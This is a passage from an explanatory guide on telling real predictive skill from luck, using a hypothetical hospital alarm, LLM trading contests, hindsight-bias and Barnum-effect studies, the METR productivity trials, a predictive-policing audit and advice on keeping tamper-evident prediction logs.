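So far, the comparison has been with a system that guesses and is right half the time. When the event is rare, a system with no skill can be right far more often. The hospital alarm that never sounds is 95% accurate, so it would have a 60% chance of being right about ten patients in a row. It would also easily pass the test for 70% accuracy, which requires 24 correct predictions out of 37, because it would get about 35 right.

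The ward should therefore compare the alarm's hits with the number that random flags would get. The random alarm averages ten hits, but the number varies between groups of a thousand patients, and about 3% of the time it will be 16 or more. If an alarm raises 200 flags, 12 hits would not be unusual by luck alone, but 16 would give the staff some reason to think it can predict.

Rare events also make testing slow, because only patients who deteriorate can produce a hit or a miss. To show that an alarm misses fewer than 5% of deteriorations, staff would have to see it catch 59 in a row. If 5% of patients deteriorate, that would take about 1,200 patients.

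### Picking the best record out of many

If 1,024 systems each guess at ten yes-or-no questions, on average one of them will get all ten right, because 1,024 is 2 multiplied by itself ten times. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,024 ≈ 63%.

Anyone who sees only that system's record will think it remarkable. The coin-flip researchers used the same arithmetic to make sure that some student saw five correct predictions.

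Buyers of AI systems often see records picked in this way. A hospital may invite twenty vendors and look hardest at the one with the best pilot. The vendor may have tested dozens of versions of its model and kept the one that scored highest. Researchers can also run a backtest, in which a system "predicts" past events, and change the settings until the results look good.

A language model's results can vary by luck even when its settings stay the same. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran models as stock traders and found that two runs of the same model, differing only in the random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that when a language model trades directly, repeated runs on identical market data can have Sharpe ratios (return relative to risk) anywhere from −1, a clear loss, to +2, a strong result by fund managers'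 standards. A vendor could get an impressive chart by running the model several times and showing only the best run.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of systems or versions tried. A guesser gets five straight hits less than 5% of the time, so a single system needs five to pass. The best of twenty needs nine, and the best of 1,024 needs fifteen. This correction is stricter than necessary if the versions are similar and tend to make the same mistakes. A bigger problem is that only the vendor knows how many versions it tried. A buyer who doesn't know can test the winner again on new cases, where its earlier luck won't help.

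A winner picked from many may still be good. If 1% of the 1,024 systems are right 90% of the time and the rest guess, three or four of the roughly ten good systems will get all ten questions right, along with about one of the guessers. So a system with a perfect record has a 78% chance of being good, as in the Bayes calculation. The danger is greatest when few or none of the candidates have any skill, because one of them will probably still get a perfect record by luck.

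Backtests of language models also have a problem that correcting for the number of tries can't fix. If a model's training data includes text from after March 2020, it includes accounts of how markets moved that month, so testing the model's trading on that month is partly a memory test. Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes a paper, "Profit Mirage", in which trading strategies with very high returns on historical data lost at least half their performance when tested on data from after the model's training cutoff.

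People can also choose where a record starts and what belongs in it. In July 2026, Spain won the men's football World Cup, as a simulation in EA Sports' football video game had predicted. It was EA's fifth correct prediction of the winner in a row. Elmarhar (2026) wrote in *EA Did It Again… Five World Cups in a Row!* that "It doesn't look like luck anymore." If EA picked a strong favourite each time, with perhaps a 20% chance of winning, the chance of getting all five right would be 1 in 3,125.

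But the run starts in 2010 and leaves out the European Championships. In 2006, EA picked the Czech Republic, which went out in the group stage, according to 3DM's *EA对世界杯的预测太准 西班牙击败法国挺进决赛* (2026). For the European Championships, EA Sports picked Germany in 2012, on a page advertising "a proven track record", and Destructoid reported that the simulation favoured England in 2024. Spain won both. With those three misses included, EA has at least five hits in eight, which luck would produce about 1% of the time, assuming the same 20% chance per tournament.

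EA also has many rivals. City AM's *Battle of the supercomputers* compared computer forecasts of Euro 2024 from sports-data companies, a university and a business insurer. If a hundred forecasters made independent picks for eight tournaments, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one would do as well as EA by luck. Real forecasters tend to pick the same few favourites, so the true figure is probably lower, but still far higher than 1 in 3,125.

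### A trading contest between language models

In October 2025, the AI research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts without human help, in a contest called Alpha Arena. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max won after 17 days with a gain of 22.3%. The Chinese model DeepSeek gained about 5%, and the four American models lost money, with OpenAI's GPT-5 down about 60%. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* presented the result as a national victory.

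Qwen3-Max won with only 43 trades in those 17 days, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). Forty-three independent yes-or-no predictions would be just enough to detect 70% accuracy, but these trades were not independent, because cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together. The model was also right much less than 70% of the time. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives win rates of 25% to 30% for all six models, so only about a dozen of Qwen3-Max's trades made money. A trader can still profit at that rate if the gains are bigger than the losses. The rules also let the models borrow until their positions were 20 times their stake, so a few lucky trades could decide the contest.

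It is therefore fairest to compare a model's total return with the returns from random trading. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated random traders with the same coins and similar borrowing and trading frequency. Ross began this work around 27 October, when Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money, and found that about 10% of the random traders did as well as the best model.

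If 10% of random traders would match Qwen3-Max's result, the chance that at least one of six entrants trading at random would do so is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. The true chance is probably somewhat lower because the models traded the same six coins. Even if a skilled model were certain to double its money, Bayes' rule implies that Qwen3-Max's result can multiply the odds that it was skilled by at most ten. Someone who initially thought there was a 1% chance that the model was skilled should have raised that to no more than about 9%.

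The markets then turned, and within about a week both leaders had lost most of their gains. Ross judged that none of the final results looked better than random trading. Nof1 acknowledged that the contest was too short and noisy to settle anything.

Nof1 held another round in late November 2025, in which eight models traded tokens linked to American technology shares. Each model entered four contests, with $10,000 in each. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of the money, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). The evidence on how Qwen3-Max, the earlier winner, performed is thin. Aigazine, in an article celebrating the new winner, put Qwen3-Max at $5,953 shortly after the round closed, a loss of about 40%. DeepSeek, the only other model to profit in October, had $5,940.

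Those losses don't prove that the October gain was luck, since the models were now trading different assets under different instructions. But Qwen made 1,418 trades in one of the four contests, compared with 43 in October, so its October record was a poor guide even to how often it would trade.

The new winner was Grok 4.20, made by Elon Musk's xAI, with a gain of 12.1% across the four contests and 34.6% in the best of them. Based on two weeks' trading, Aigazine wrote that the model had "proved it's the real deal". To correct for picking the best of 32 results, an overseer would want evidence that fewer than one in 640 random trading runs would gain at least 34.6%. As of late November 2026, Nof1 had not started its next season, so the contest had not yet tested that record again.

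A trading contest has a winner even if none of the entrants can trade well, so a win is weak evidence of skill. ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle followed 11 trading contests between AI models and found at least one profitable model in each, though the median model made money in only two.

Wang's backtest is better evidence than any of these contests, because it covers 91 runs of six models across a rising market, a falling one and a crash. The models saw each headline only after the minute it was published. Wang then separated out the part of each return that came from general market movements and investment style. Investors call the rest alpha and treat it as a sign of skill. Alpha was not statistically significant in any of the 91 runs, and the models' picks did no better than random picks from the same industry on the same day.

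Language models may do better on narrower questions. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha asked ten of them to predict the direction of companies' earnings estimates, and ThinkAdvisor reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025, the best result so far. Random guessing would be unlikely to give even the best of ten models that score over more than about 50 independent predictions, but it may be too weak a benchmark. If 65% of the estimates moved the same way that quarter, a program that always predicted that direction would have done almost as well.

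## Deciding what counts as correct before the outcome is known

Any calculation about luck starts from a count of correct predictions, and people who already know the outcomes have a lot of freedom in deciding what to count as correct. If nobody has written down what the hospital alarm's flags mean, staff can count many of its false alarms as hits without misstating any facts.

### How a false alarm becomes a hit

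If the alarm flags a patient on Monday morning and the patient is fine on Tuesday morning, staff who like the alarm can still call it correct. They can keep waiting and count a collapse on Friday, or decide that a brief drop in blood pressure was close enough. They can also search the patient's notes for signs of danger and conclude that the alarm had detected a real problem.

All of these make the predicted event more common, so a random alarm gets more hits. If staff adopt a looser definition that 20% of patients meet, the random alarm's expected hits rise from 10 to 40.

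| What counts as deterioration | Among the 200 flagged patients | Among the 800 others |
|---|---|---|
| Strict event | 10 (5%) | 40 (5%) |
| Looser event | 40 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| Looser event for flagged patients, strict event for the others | 40 (20%) | 40 (5%) |

Forty hits sound much better than ten, but the looser event is just as common among unflagged patients, so the alarm still has no skill. It is more dangerous to apply the loose definition to flagged patients and the strict one to the rest, as in the bottom row of the table. This can easily happen because staff have a reason to look again at flagged patients but seldom reread the notes of the other 800. The alarm then seems to pick out patients at four times the normal risk and to catch half of all deteriorations (40 of 80).

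A wider time window also produces extra hits. If 5% of patients deteriorate on any given day, and the risk stays the same from day to day, the share who deteriorate within d days is

1 − 0.95^d.

A random alarm's chance of a hit is 14% over three days and 30% over a week, so waiting a week instead of a day would raise its expected hits from 10 to 60. Counting more kinds of events has a similar effect. If four unrelated events each happen to 5% of patients, about 18.5% of patients will have at least one.

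### How knowing the outcome changes a judgment

Staff can do all this in good faith because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome, once known, as more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, each with four possible outcomes. One event was a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students learned nothing about how the event ended. The others read that one of the four outcomes had happened, though for most of them this was false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

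In one group of students, those who had read no outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57%. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave the Gurkhas a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who had read no outcome. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across different events and classes. In every one, students who had read an outcome rated it more likely than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

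The students also disagreed about which facts had mattered. The description mentioned that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Similarly, a nurse who knows that a patient collapsed will probably consider the patient's slightly raised pulse from the day before more relevant than a nurse who doesn't know would.

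Learning that something happened can be evidence that it was likely, as Fischhoff acknowledged, so part of the increase might be reasonable. In the second experiment, which addresses this objection, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. That should have removed the increase, but it only fell to 9.2 points. In another study, people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When they tried to recall their estimates up to six months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had happened.

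Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success from 2021, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failures from 2024 and 2025. But Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, count more than 800 papers that feature the bias, and report it in many countries, in young and old people, and in fields including medical diagnosis. The bias is therefore well established, although 10.8 points may be a poor guide to its size elsewhere.

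Fischhoff's students knew the outcome and misjudged how likely it had been. A doctor deciding whether an alarm was right has the reverse problem of knowing the prediction and having to judge the outcome. The two biases may differ in size. But asking the students to ignore what they knew barely helped, and asking a doctor to ignore the alarm may not help much either, so it is safer if the doctor never sees it.

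### Predictions that fit almost anyone

If a prediction is vague enough, it can seem correct without anyone reinterpreting the outcome. The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated this on 39 students in an introductory class and reported it in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). The students filled in a questionnaire about their interests and hopes, and a week later each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from a newsstand astrology book.

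On a scale from zero to five, all but one of the students rated the questionnaire at least four for how well it revealed personality. They accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements on average, and 38 of the 39 agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves. The statements were true of most students, but the questionnaire deserved no credit for this. Any student's sketch would have suited the others just as well, so the questionnaire had no skill relative to a baseline of giving everyone the same sketch.

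Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum. Sketchplanations' *The Barnum effect* quotes Paul Meehl, who proposed the name for procedures that seem to succeed because their statements are trivial or are safe guesses given population base rates. The effect is still easy to produce. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect*, 2,269 psychology students took a fake test online, and 85% rated its effectiveness above the neutral point.

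Forer's students were more critical when they marked the statements one at a time. Only 12 of them agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. One student accepted five statements and rated the sketch two out of five, but rated the questionnaire four. An overseer who asks staff whether the alarm "does a good job" can expect similarly generous answers, and will learn more by asking about one patient and one event at a time.

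People also believe invented predictions that they think an AI made for them. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, had 238 people answer questions about their birth and personality and then play an investment game. Each person read three predictions about their future investing. The researchers had prepared these generic predictions in advance, but participants believed they came from astrology, personality psychology and an AI. Half the participants read that they were rational investors whose portfolios would do better than average, and half that they were impulsive and would do worse.

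Participants who believed the astrological and personality predictions tended to believe the AI prediction too. On a seven-point scale, participants rated unflattering predictions 1.19 points less valid than flattering ones, whatever the source. They also rated the AI's predictions 0.66 points more valid than the astrological ones. Lee's (2024) thesis on the same 238 people, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, found that flattering predictions also seemed more personal, reliable and useful.

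Lee and colleagues describe belief in AI predictions as a "rational superstition", but the correlation is weak evidence for that. In the published examples, the three predictions open differently, with lines about the Moon, a Myers-Briggs profile or the participant's "digital echo", and then describe the investor in identical words. Anyone who thought the description fitted them had a good reason to rate all three highly. It was also reasonable for participants to believe the researchers, who had told them that the predictions were personal.

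The experiment cannot show how people react when an AI's prediction fails, because nobody saw any outcomes. It measured only what people said they believed, so we also don't know whether they would have invested differently. The predictions would have been hard to check too, because "higher-than-average performance in the long run" could mean that a portfolio beats the other participants' portfolios over ten years or that it beats a savings account over thirty.

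In *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people in China who regularly use generative AI for fortune-telling, and studied 1,842 posts in online communities. They found that users often repeated a question with slight changes until the answer matched their expectations. Interviews with habitual users can't show how common this is among other people. But anyone who asks a chatbot the same question five times may have five different predictions to choose from once the outcome is known. A fair test has to specify in advance which answer counts, and the simplest choice is the first.

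### How experts defend failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts of political and economic events from experts and studying how they reacted when they were wrong. His 2005 book on the project, *Expert Political Judgment*, lists seven defences the experts used, all of which would work equally well for the alarm.

| Defence | What someone on the ward might say | What to settle beforehand |
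|---|---|---|
| The conditions for the forecast did not hold | "The nurses entered the readings late." | Which patients and readings qualify |
| Something unexpected intervened | "A new drug saved him." | Whether such patients still count |
| It almost happened | "Her blood pressure did drop." | The exact event |
| Only the timing was off | "He collapsed on Friday." | The time window |
| Nobody can predict such things | "These patients are all different." | The baseline the alarm must beat |
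| It was the right mistake to make | "Better a wasted visit than a death." | How many false alarms are acceptable per hit |
| An unlikely outcome happened | "We never said it was certain." | The probability |

In its summary of a talk by Tetlock, the Long Now Foundation (2007) mentions two of these excuses: that the event almost happened and that the forecast was the right mistake. It advises forecasters to keep "brutally honest score."

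Any of the seven defences can be true. A new drug may have kept a patient out of intensive care, and an event with a 30% chance happens three times in ten. But experts use these arguments mostly after failures. A forecaster who was right seldom points out that the prediction was nearly wrong or that the timing was lucky. If the ward decides in advance what counts as correct, the same rules apply to the alarm's hits and its false alarms.

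Some claims are framed so that no outcome could count against them. Slate Star Codex (2016) quotes a passage from *Superforecasting*, a book by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, about Galen, a physician to Rome's emperors. According to the passage, Galen wrote that everyone who drank a certain remedy soon recovered, except those it did not help, who all died. He concluded that the remedy failed only in incurable cases. Before a test starts, an overseer can guard against this by describing a result that would show the system doesn't work.

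### Writing the rule

Tetlock's own questions left the experts less room for argument. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes according to how likely they thought each was, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Even then, someone has to choose which published figure to use. If statisticians first estimate growth at 1.7% and later revise it to 1.8%, the correct answer moves from the lowest band to the middle one.

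A testable prediction therefore needs a written event, population, time window, probability and data source. It also needs a resolution rule, which is a procedure, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the prediction came true. Here is a bad rule for the alarm:

> A flag is correct if the patient gets noticeably worse soon afterwards.

And here is a better one:

> Each adult patient enters the test once, at 8 a.m. on their second day in hospital. The event has happened if, before 8 a.m. the next day, the intensive care log records the patient's arrival or the hospital register records the patient's death. Otherwise it has not happened.

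Two people applying the bad rule separately would disagree about many patients. They also couldn't apply it to an unflagged patient, because "soon afterwards" would have no starting point. The better rule counts time from the same hour for everyone, so a clerk can apply it to all 1,000 patients without knowing which ones the alarm flagged. It includes death because a patient who died before reaching intensive care would otherwise count as stable.

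The alarm gives only flags, so its supplier should state in advance what proportion of flagged patients will have the event, because the ward can't check a promise only to find "high-risk patients". If the supplier promises 15%, it has predicted 30 hits in 200 flags, and the random alarm's 10 would clearly fall short.

The ward should also decide how to handle the awkward cases it can foresee. If a surgeon booked an intensive care bed for a patient before the test began, predicting that admission takes no skill, so the ward could exclude such patients from the start. If a patient needs intensive care when the unit is full, the ward could count a doctor's written request for a bed as an arrival, as long as it does so for every patient. It also has to decide what to do about patients who go home within the 24 hours or who have agreed with their doctors not to have intensive care.

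Some cases will still arise that nobody anticipated. Whoever decides how to count them should do so before learning whether the alarm flagged the patient, and should write the decision down so that it applies to similar patients later. If the rule itself turns out to be bad, the ward can change it for future patients, but rescoring past patients under it would let staff choose whichever definition makes the alarm look better.

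### A judge who cannot see the flags

A log can show whether a patient reached intensive care, but some outcomes require a person to read the notes and form an opinion. That person should not know what the alarm predicted.

Suppose 150 of the 1,000 patients never reach intensive care but arguably deteriorate. On average, the random alarm flags 30 of them. A judge who can't see the flags counts half of the ambiguous patients in each group as having deteriorated. That adds 15 cases to the 10 clear ones among the flagged patients, and 60 to the 40 clear ones among the rest. The deterioration rate is then 12.5% in both groups, so the judge's leniency hasn't made the alarm look skilled.

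A judge who can see the flags might count two-thirds of the flagged ambiguous patients and one-third of the unflagged ones, bringing the totals to 30 of the 200 flagged patients (15%) and 80 of the 800 others (10%). A gap that large in the alarm's favour would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The random alarm would pass a test at the 5% level purely because of how the judge read the ambiguous notes.

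To keep the judge blind, someone else has to remove the flags from the notes, along with remarks such as "attended after alarm", and shuffle the patients. It helps to have two judges who work separately. If they often disagree, the rule is unclear, and the ward should rewrite it before anyone matches outcomes to flags. To save work, the judges could read the notes of all 200 flagged patients and a random sample of 200 others, and count each patient in the sample four times. Blinding the judge can't correct for a flag that changed how staff treated the patient, so that effect has to be handled separately.

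### Keeping the near misses

A strict rule can discard useful information. Suppose a nurse responds to an alarm, finds that the patient's blood pressure is falling and gives fluids, and the patient recovers on the ward. Most nurses would call that a good warning, but a rule that counts only intensive care admissions and deaths would treat it as a false alarm. A ward that used only that rule might reject a system that is good at finding patients who need help.

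The ward can keep such cases by defining a second outcome in advance. It might include emergency fluids, new oxygen treatment or an urgent call to a doctor within the same 24 hours, as well as intensive care and death. If 20% of all patients meet this definition, 200 random flags would produce 40 hits on average, so 40 hits are no evidence of skill. The ward must also check unflagged patients for the second outcome, and report both results whichever looks better.

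Because the looser outcome is more common, testing on it can also detect skill that the strict outcome would miss. Suppose the patients an alarm flags are one and a half times as likely as the average patient to have each outcome. The alarm would average 15 hits on the strict outcome and 60 on the looser one. The ward should halve the 5% threshold for each outcome, as it would when testing two systems, so the alarm needs 17 strict hits or 51 looser ones to pass. It would reach 17 strict hits only about a third of the time, but 51 looser ones more than nine times in ten.

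An alarm might pass only on the looser outcome, and the ward might not think that emergency fluids and urgent calls justify 200 bedside visits. Before anyone sees either score, the ward should therefore decide which outcome the purchase depends on.

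## Keeping a record of every prediction

A clear rule for what counts as correct is only useful if staff apply it to every prediction. Without a written record, they can apply it only to the predictions they remember, which are rarely a fair sample.

Suppose the ward's staff remember 80% of the random alarm's 10 hits and 20% of its 190 false alarms, or 8 hits and 38 false alarms. The alarm then seems to have been right 8 times in 46, or 17% of the time, when the true figure is 5%. Because staff are four times as likely to remember a hit as a false alarm, the odds that a flag was a hit seem four times as high as they were, 4:19 instead of 1:19. The same recall rates would make the selective alarm, half of whose flags are hits, seem right 80% of the time.

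This tally leaves out the 40 missed cases. When an unflagged patient collapses, staff remember the collapse, but nothing about it reminds them of the alarm.

### Why hits are easier to remember

In *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) quotes Francis Bacon's complaint from 1620 that people who believe in omens "mark the events where they are fulfilled" and overlook the failures, even when failures are much more common. Bacon blamed the pleasure people take in such beliefs, but staff who don't like the alarm could make the same mistake. When a flagged patient collapses, everyone remembers the flag. But if the prediction had no deadline, no single moment shows that it was a false alarm. A patient who is fine on Monday evening might still get worse on Tuesday, and by Friday nobody is thinking about the flag.

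Madey and Gilovich (1993), in *Effect of Temporal Focus on the Recall of Expectancy-Consistent and Expectancy-Inconsistent Information*, tested this idea in four experiments. Watt, Ashley and colleagues (2014) describe the method in *Psychological factors in precognitive dream experiences*. Participants read what they believed were a student's diaries, one of dreams and one of daily events. Each dream was paired with an event that either confirmed or contradicted it. For example, after an "ominous dream of terrible failure", the student asked a man for a date, and he either refused or accepted. After a short unrelated task, participants wrote down as many of the pairs as they could. They remembered two to three times as many confirmed pairs as contradicted ones.

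People's memory was more balanced when they knew in advance when the relevant events were likely to happen. In the fourth experiment, Madey and Gilovich also measured how long people spent on each event. Without a known time, people spent longer on the confirming events, so part of the bias arises before anyone has had time to forget. A 24-hour deadline like the one in the ward's resolution rule should therefore help staff notice false alarms, because a flag followed by an uneventful day becomes a failed prediction when the deadline passes. The deadline would help much less with missed cases, because they have no flag from which to count the 24 hours.

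Watt and colleagues repeated the diary experiment with 85 people, mostly students. On average, participants remembered 2.09 of the four confirmed pairs and 0.86 of the four contradicted ones, a ratio of about 2.4 to 1. At that ratio, staff would remember the random alarm as being right 11% of the time. The ratio on a real ward could be quite different, since participants had read only ten diary entries and took the memory test minutes later. It might well be higher, because the contradicting diary entries described events, whereas nothing happens after most false alarms. Disbelievers in the paranormal showed the bias too, so scepticism about an alarm may not protect staff from it. The researchers did not test whether a known time removes the bias.

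In other settings, people remember the failures better. Hastie and Kumar found in 1979 that people who had learned what someone was like remembered behaviour that clashed with that impression better than behaviour that fitted it, and later reviews of many experiments supported this finding. But in a 2020 experiment, when Frankenstein and colleagues had people predict the behaviour first, the behaviour that fitted was easier to remember.

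People may also remember unusual cases best. *The least likely of times* (2005) reports that people who were asked to recall any instance of an event recalled one just as atypical as people who were asked for an atypical one. Only the first group made extreme forecasts about how they would feel in future, apparently because they did not realize that their example was unusual. The rare, dramatic cases are hits for a random alarm but failures for a very good one. If staff remembered 20% of the selective alarm's hits and 80% of its false alarms, they would think it was right 20% of the time instead of half. An overseer who doesn't know whether staff remember hits or failures better can't correct for the difference.

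### When the record contradicts the impression

About a third of people report having foreseen something, often in a dream, but predictions recorded in advance are much less impressive. Watt and colleagues describe a 1933 study in which Besterman asked people to write down their dreams on waking, mail a copy, and report any later event that matched. In the first series, Besterman judged two of 265 dreams to be "moderately" prophetic.

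A recent example comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The programmers forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. According to the recorded times, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The study tested AI that helps people work, not AI that makes predictions, so it bears only on how far to trust people's impressions afterwards.

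The programmers themselves recorded how long each task had taken when they finished it, and those records contradicted their impression when they looked back over the whole study. Faulty memory may not be the only reason. They had expected a speed-up from the start, and nobody could see how long the same task would have taken the other way. Even after working both ways, they had barely changed their estimate.

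The slowdown may no longer hold. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

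METR (2026) thinks programmers were probably working faster with AI by early 2026, but calls the trial's data unreliable because so much is missing. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing, and timing the remaining tasks carefully could not correct for their absence. A hospital log would have the same flaw if staff chose which patients to enter.

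Since then, METR has had to rely on weaker or less public evidence. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR warns that such reports may be too high. Its own staff gave lower estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusions against it.

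### An audit of crime predictions

The American company Geolitica, formerly PredPol, sold police departments software that named places where particular crimes were likely during a particular shift. On the company's website, a sergeant from Plainfield, New Jersey, recalled a success: "PredPol prediction and robbery was 10 ft. away." The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 of the software's predictions for Plainfield, all from 2018, with the town's crime reports. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime of the right type, in the right place and during the right shift.

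The sergeant's story may still be true. According to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), the software made 5,722 predictions of robbery or aggravated assault in places that no patrol visited, and 32 of them came true. Some of those 32 overlapped, so they covered only 20 of the 139 reported crimes. Any of the 20 would make a good story for a website, but hardly anyone would tell a story about one of the 5,690 predictions that did not come true.

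A success rate of 0.6% sounds terrible, but these are rare crimes, so the rate needs a baseline. The Markup judged the software slightly better than throwing darts at a map. The darts' score can be roughly estimated. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or 167 million square feet, and The Markup counted a match anywhere within a box of 0.36 million square feet. Each shift lasted 11.25 hours, and the audit covered 297 days, or 7,128 hours. The chance that a random box would match a robbery or assault during one shift is therefore about

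139 × (0.36 ÷ 167) × (11.25 ÷ 7,128) ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05%.

By this estimate, the software did about twelve times as well as darts at predicting robberies and assaults, which is better than The Markup's comparison suggests. But police already know where crime tends to happen. The Markup cites Seattle research that found half of reported crime happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. Someone who always predicted crime on those blocks would do about eleven times as well as darts. If Plainfield's crime is similarly concentrated, an officer with a list of the usual trouble spots could have done about as well as the software. The software's burglary predictions were worse, with a success rate of 0.1%.

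The audit was possible only because reporters could combine three sets of records. They had found the predictions on an unprotected server, and Plainfield gave them its crime reports and a record of where officers had patrolled. They had asked 38 departments for patrol records, but only Plainfield supplied enough to use. The patrol record mattered because Geolitica argued that a police visit could prevent the predicted crime. The reporters therefore left out the 129 predictions whose locations officers had visited. They got much the same result when they reran the analysis with those predictions included. Plainfield police said they had rarely, if ever, used the software to direct patrols, so the visits were coincidences.

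### What to write down

The ward's log should have one row for every patient who qualifies for the test, taken automatically from the hospital's admissions register. A log built from the alarm's own list of flags would omit every case the alarm missed, and one that relied on staff to supply the rows could have the same kind of gaps as METR's second trial.

The computer should record the time, model version, input and output at 8 a.m., before anyone can know the outcome. The input should be an exact copy of the readings the alarm received, because staff may later correct a wrong blood pressure, and nobody could then tell which reading the alarm had used. If a system gives a probability, the log should include the number, since people can later remember "60%" as "very likely" or "could go either way". Nickerson describes research by Deanna Kuhn in which children and young adults remembered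 evidence as fitting their theories better than it had, sometimes because they misremembered the theory.

Staff then record what they did and when, or that they did nothing. Whoever judges the outcome enters it in a separate file, without seeing the flag, and a clerk joins the two files at the end. If nobody can find out what happened to a patient, the entry should read "unknown", because a reader could mistake a blank for "no event".

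Patients whom the ward excludes should stay in the log, with the reason, the time and the name of the person who made the decision. An overseer can then check whether the exclusions make the alarm look more accurate. The random alarm flags a fifth of patients, so about a fifth of the excluded patients should have flags. If 45 of 50 excluded patients had flags that turned out to be false, someone has probably been excluding false alarms to improve the results.

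Here is a made-up extract from the joined log, without the inputs:

| No. | Logged | Version | Output | What staff did | Outcome within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 411 | Mon 08:00 | 2.3 | Flag | Nurse visited at 08:10 | No event |
| 412 | Mon 08:00 | 2.3 | No flag | Usual care | Intensive care, Tue 02:15 |
| 413 | Mon 08:00 | 2.3 | Flag | Usual care | Excluded: surgeon booked the bed on Sunday |
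| 415 | Tue 08:00 | 2.4 | No flag | Usual care | No event |

Patient 411 is a false alarm, and patient 412 is a missed case that staff would probably never have connected with the alarm. An overseer should also look into why row 414 is missing from the extract and why the model changed overnight.

### Deleted rows and silent updates

Deleting some of the failures can make a record look much better. If someone removed 95 of the random alarm's 190 false alarms, its flags would appear to be right 9.5% of the time instead of 5%. But the log would then have only 905 rows for the register's 1,000 patients, and the row numbers would have gaps.

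A more careful cheat would renumber the rows and alter the register, so a log that matters a lot needs stronger protection. One method uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from text and that changes if anyone alters the text. Each row includes the hash of the row before it, so an edit or deletion leaves a mismatch in the next row. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the later hashes, so the ward can send the latest hash to an outside auditor every evening. The auditor's copy will expose any later rewriting. Staff should correct honest mistakes by adding a new row that refers to the old one.

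The overseer should start a new tally whenever the predictor's version changes. If version 2.3 made 300 predictions without an error and version 2.4 has made only ten, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1% to 26%, even if the supplier believes the two versions are very similar. The overseer can still use the old record as background evidence, but should not add it to the new tally.

Suppliers may also update a model without changing the version number. To catch this, the overseer can keep the inputs of 50 past patients and run them through the system every morning, away from the ward. If a system normally gives the same output for the same input, any difference means something has changed. Language models often vary from one run to the next, so the overseer would have to run each case several times and look for a shift in the overall pattern. This test would probably expose the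 random alarm on the second morning, when it flagged different patients from the same 50.

A rise in the number of flags is another warning sign. Suppose an overnight fault turns the selective alarm into the random one. Staff who count rescues won't notice, because both alarms produce about ten rescues per thousand patients. But if 50 new patients enter the log each day, the flags will jump from about one a day to about ten. Flags can also rise because the patients are sicker, as in a flu outbreak. The inputs of the 50 saved cases never change, so these cases help staff tell whether the cause is a fault or sicker patients.

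## Scoring the record for calibration and skill

Many systems give probabilities instead of plain flags, and a single outcome can't show whether a probability was right. An overseer has to score many probabilities together, using a score that a system can't improve by exaggerating.

### Calibration and discrimination

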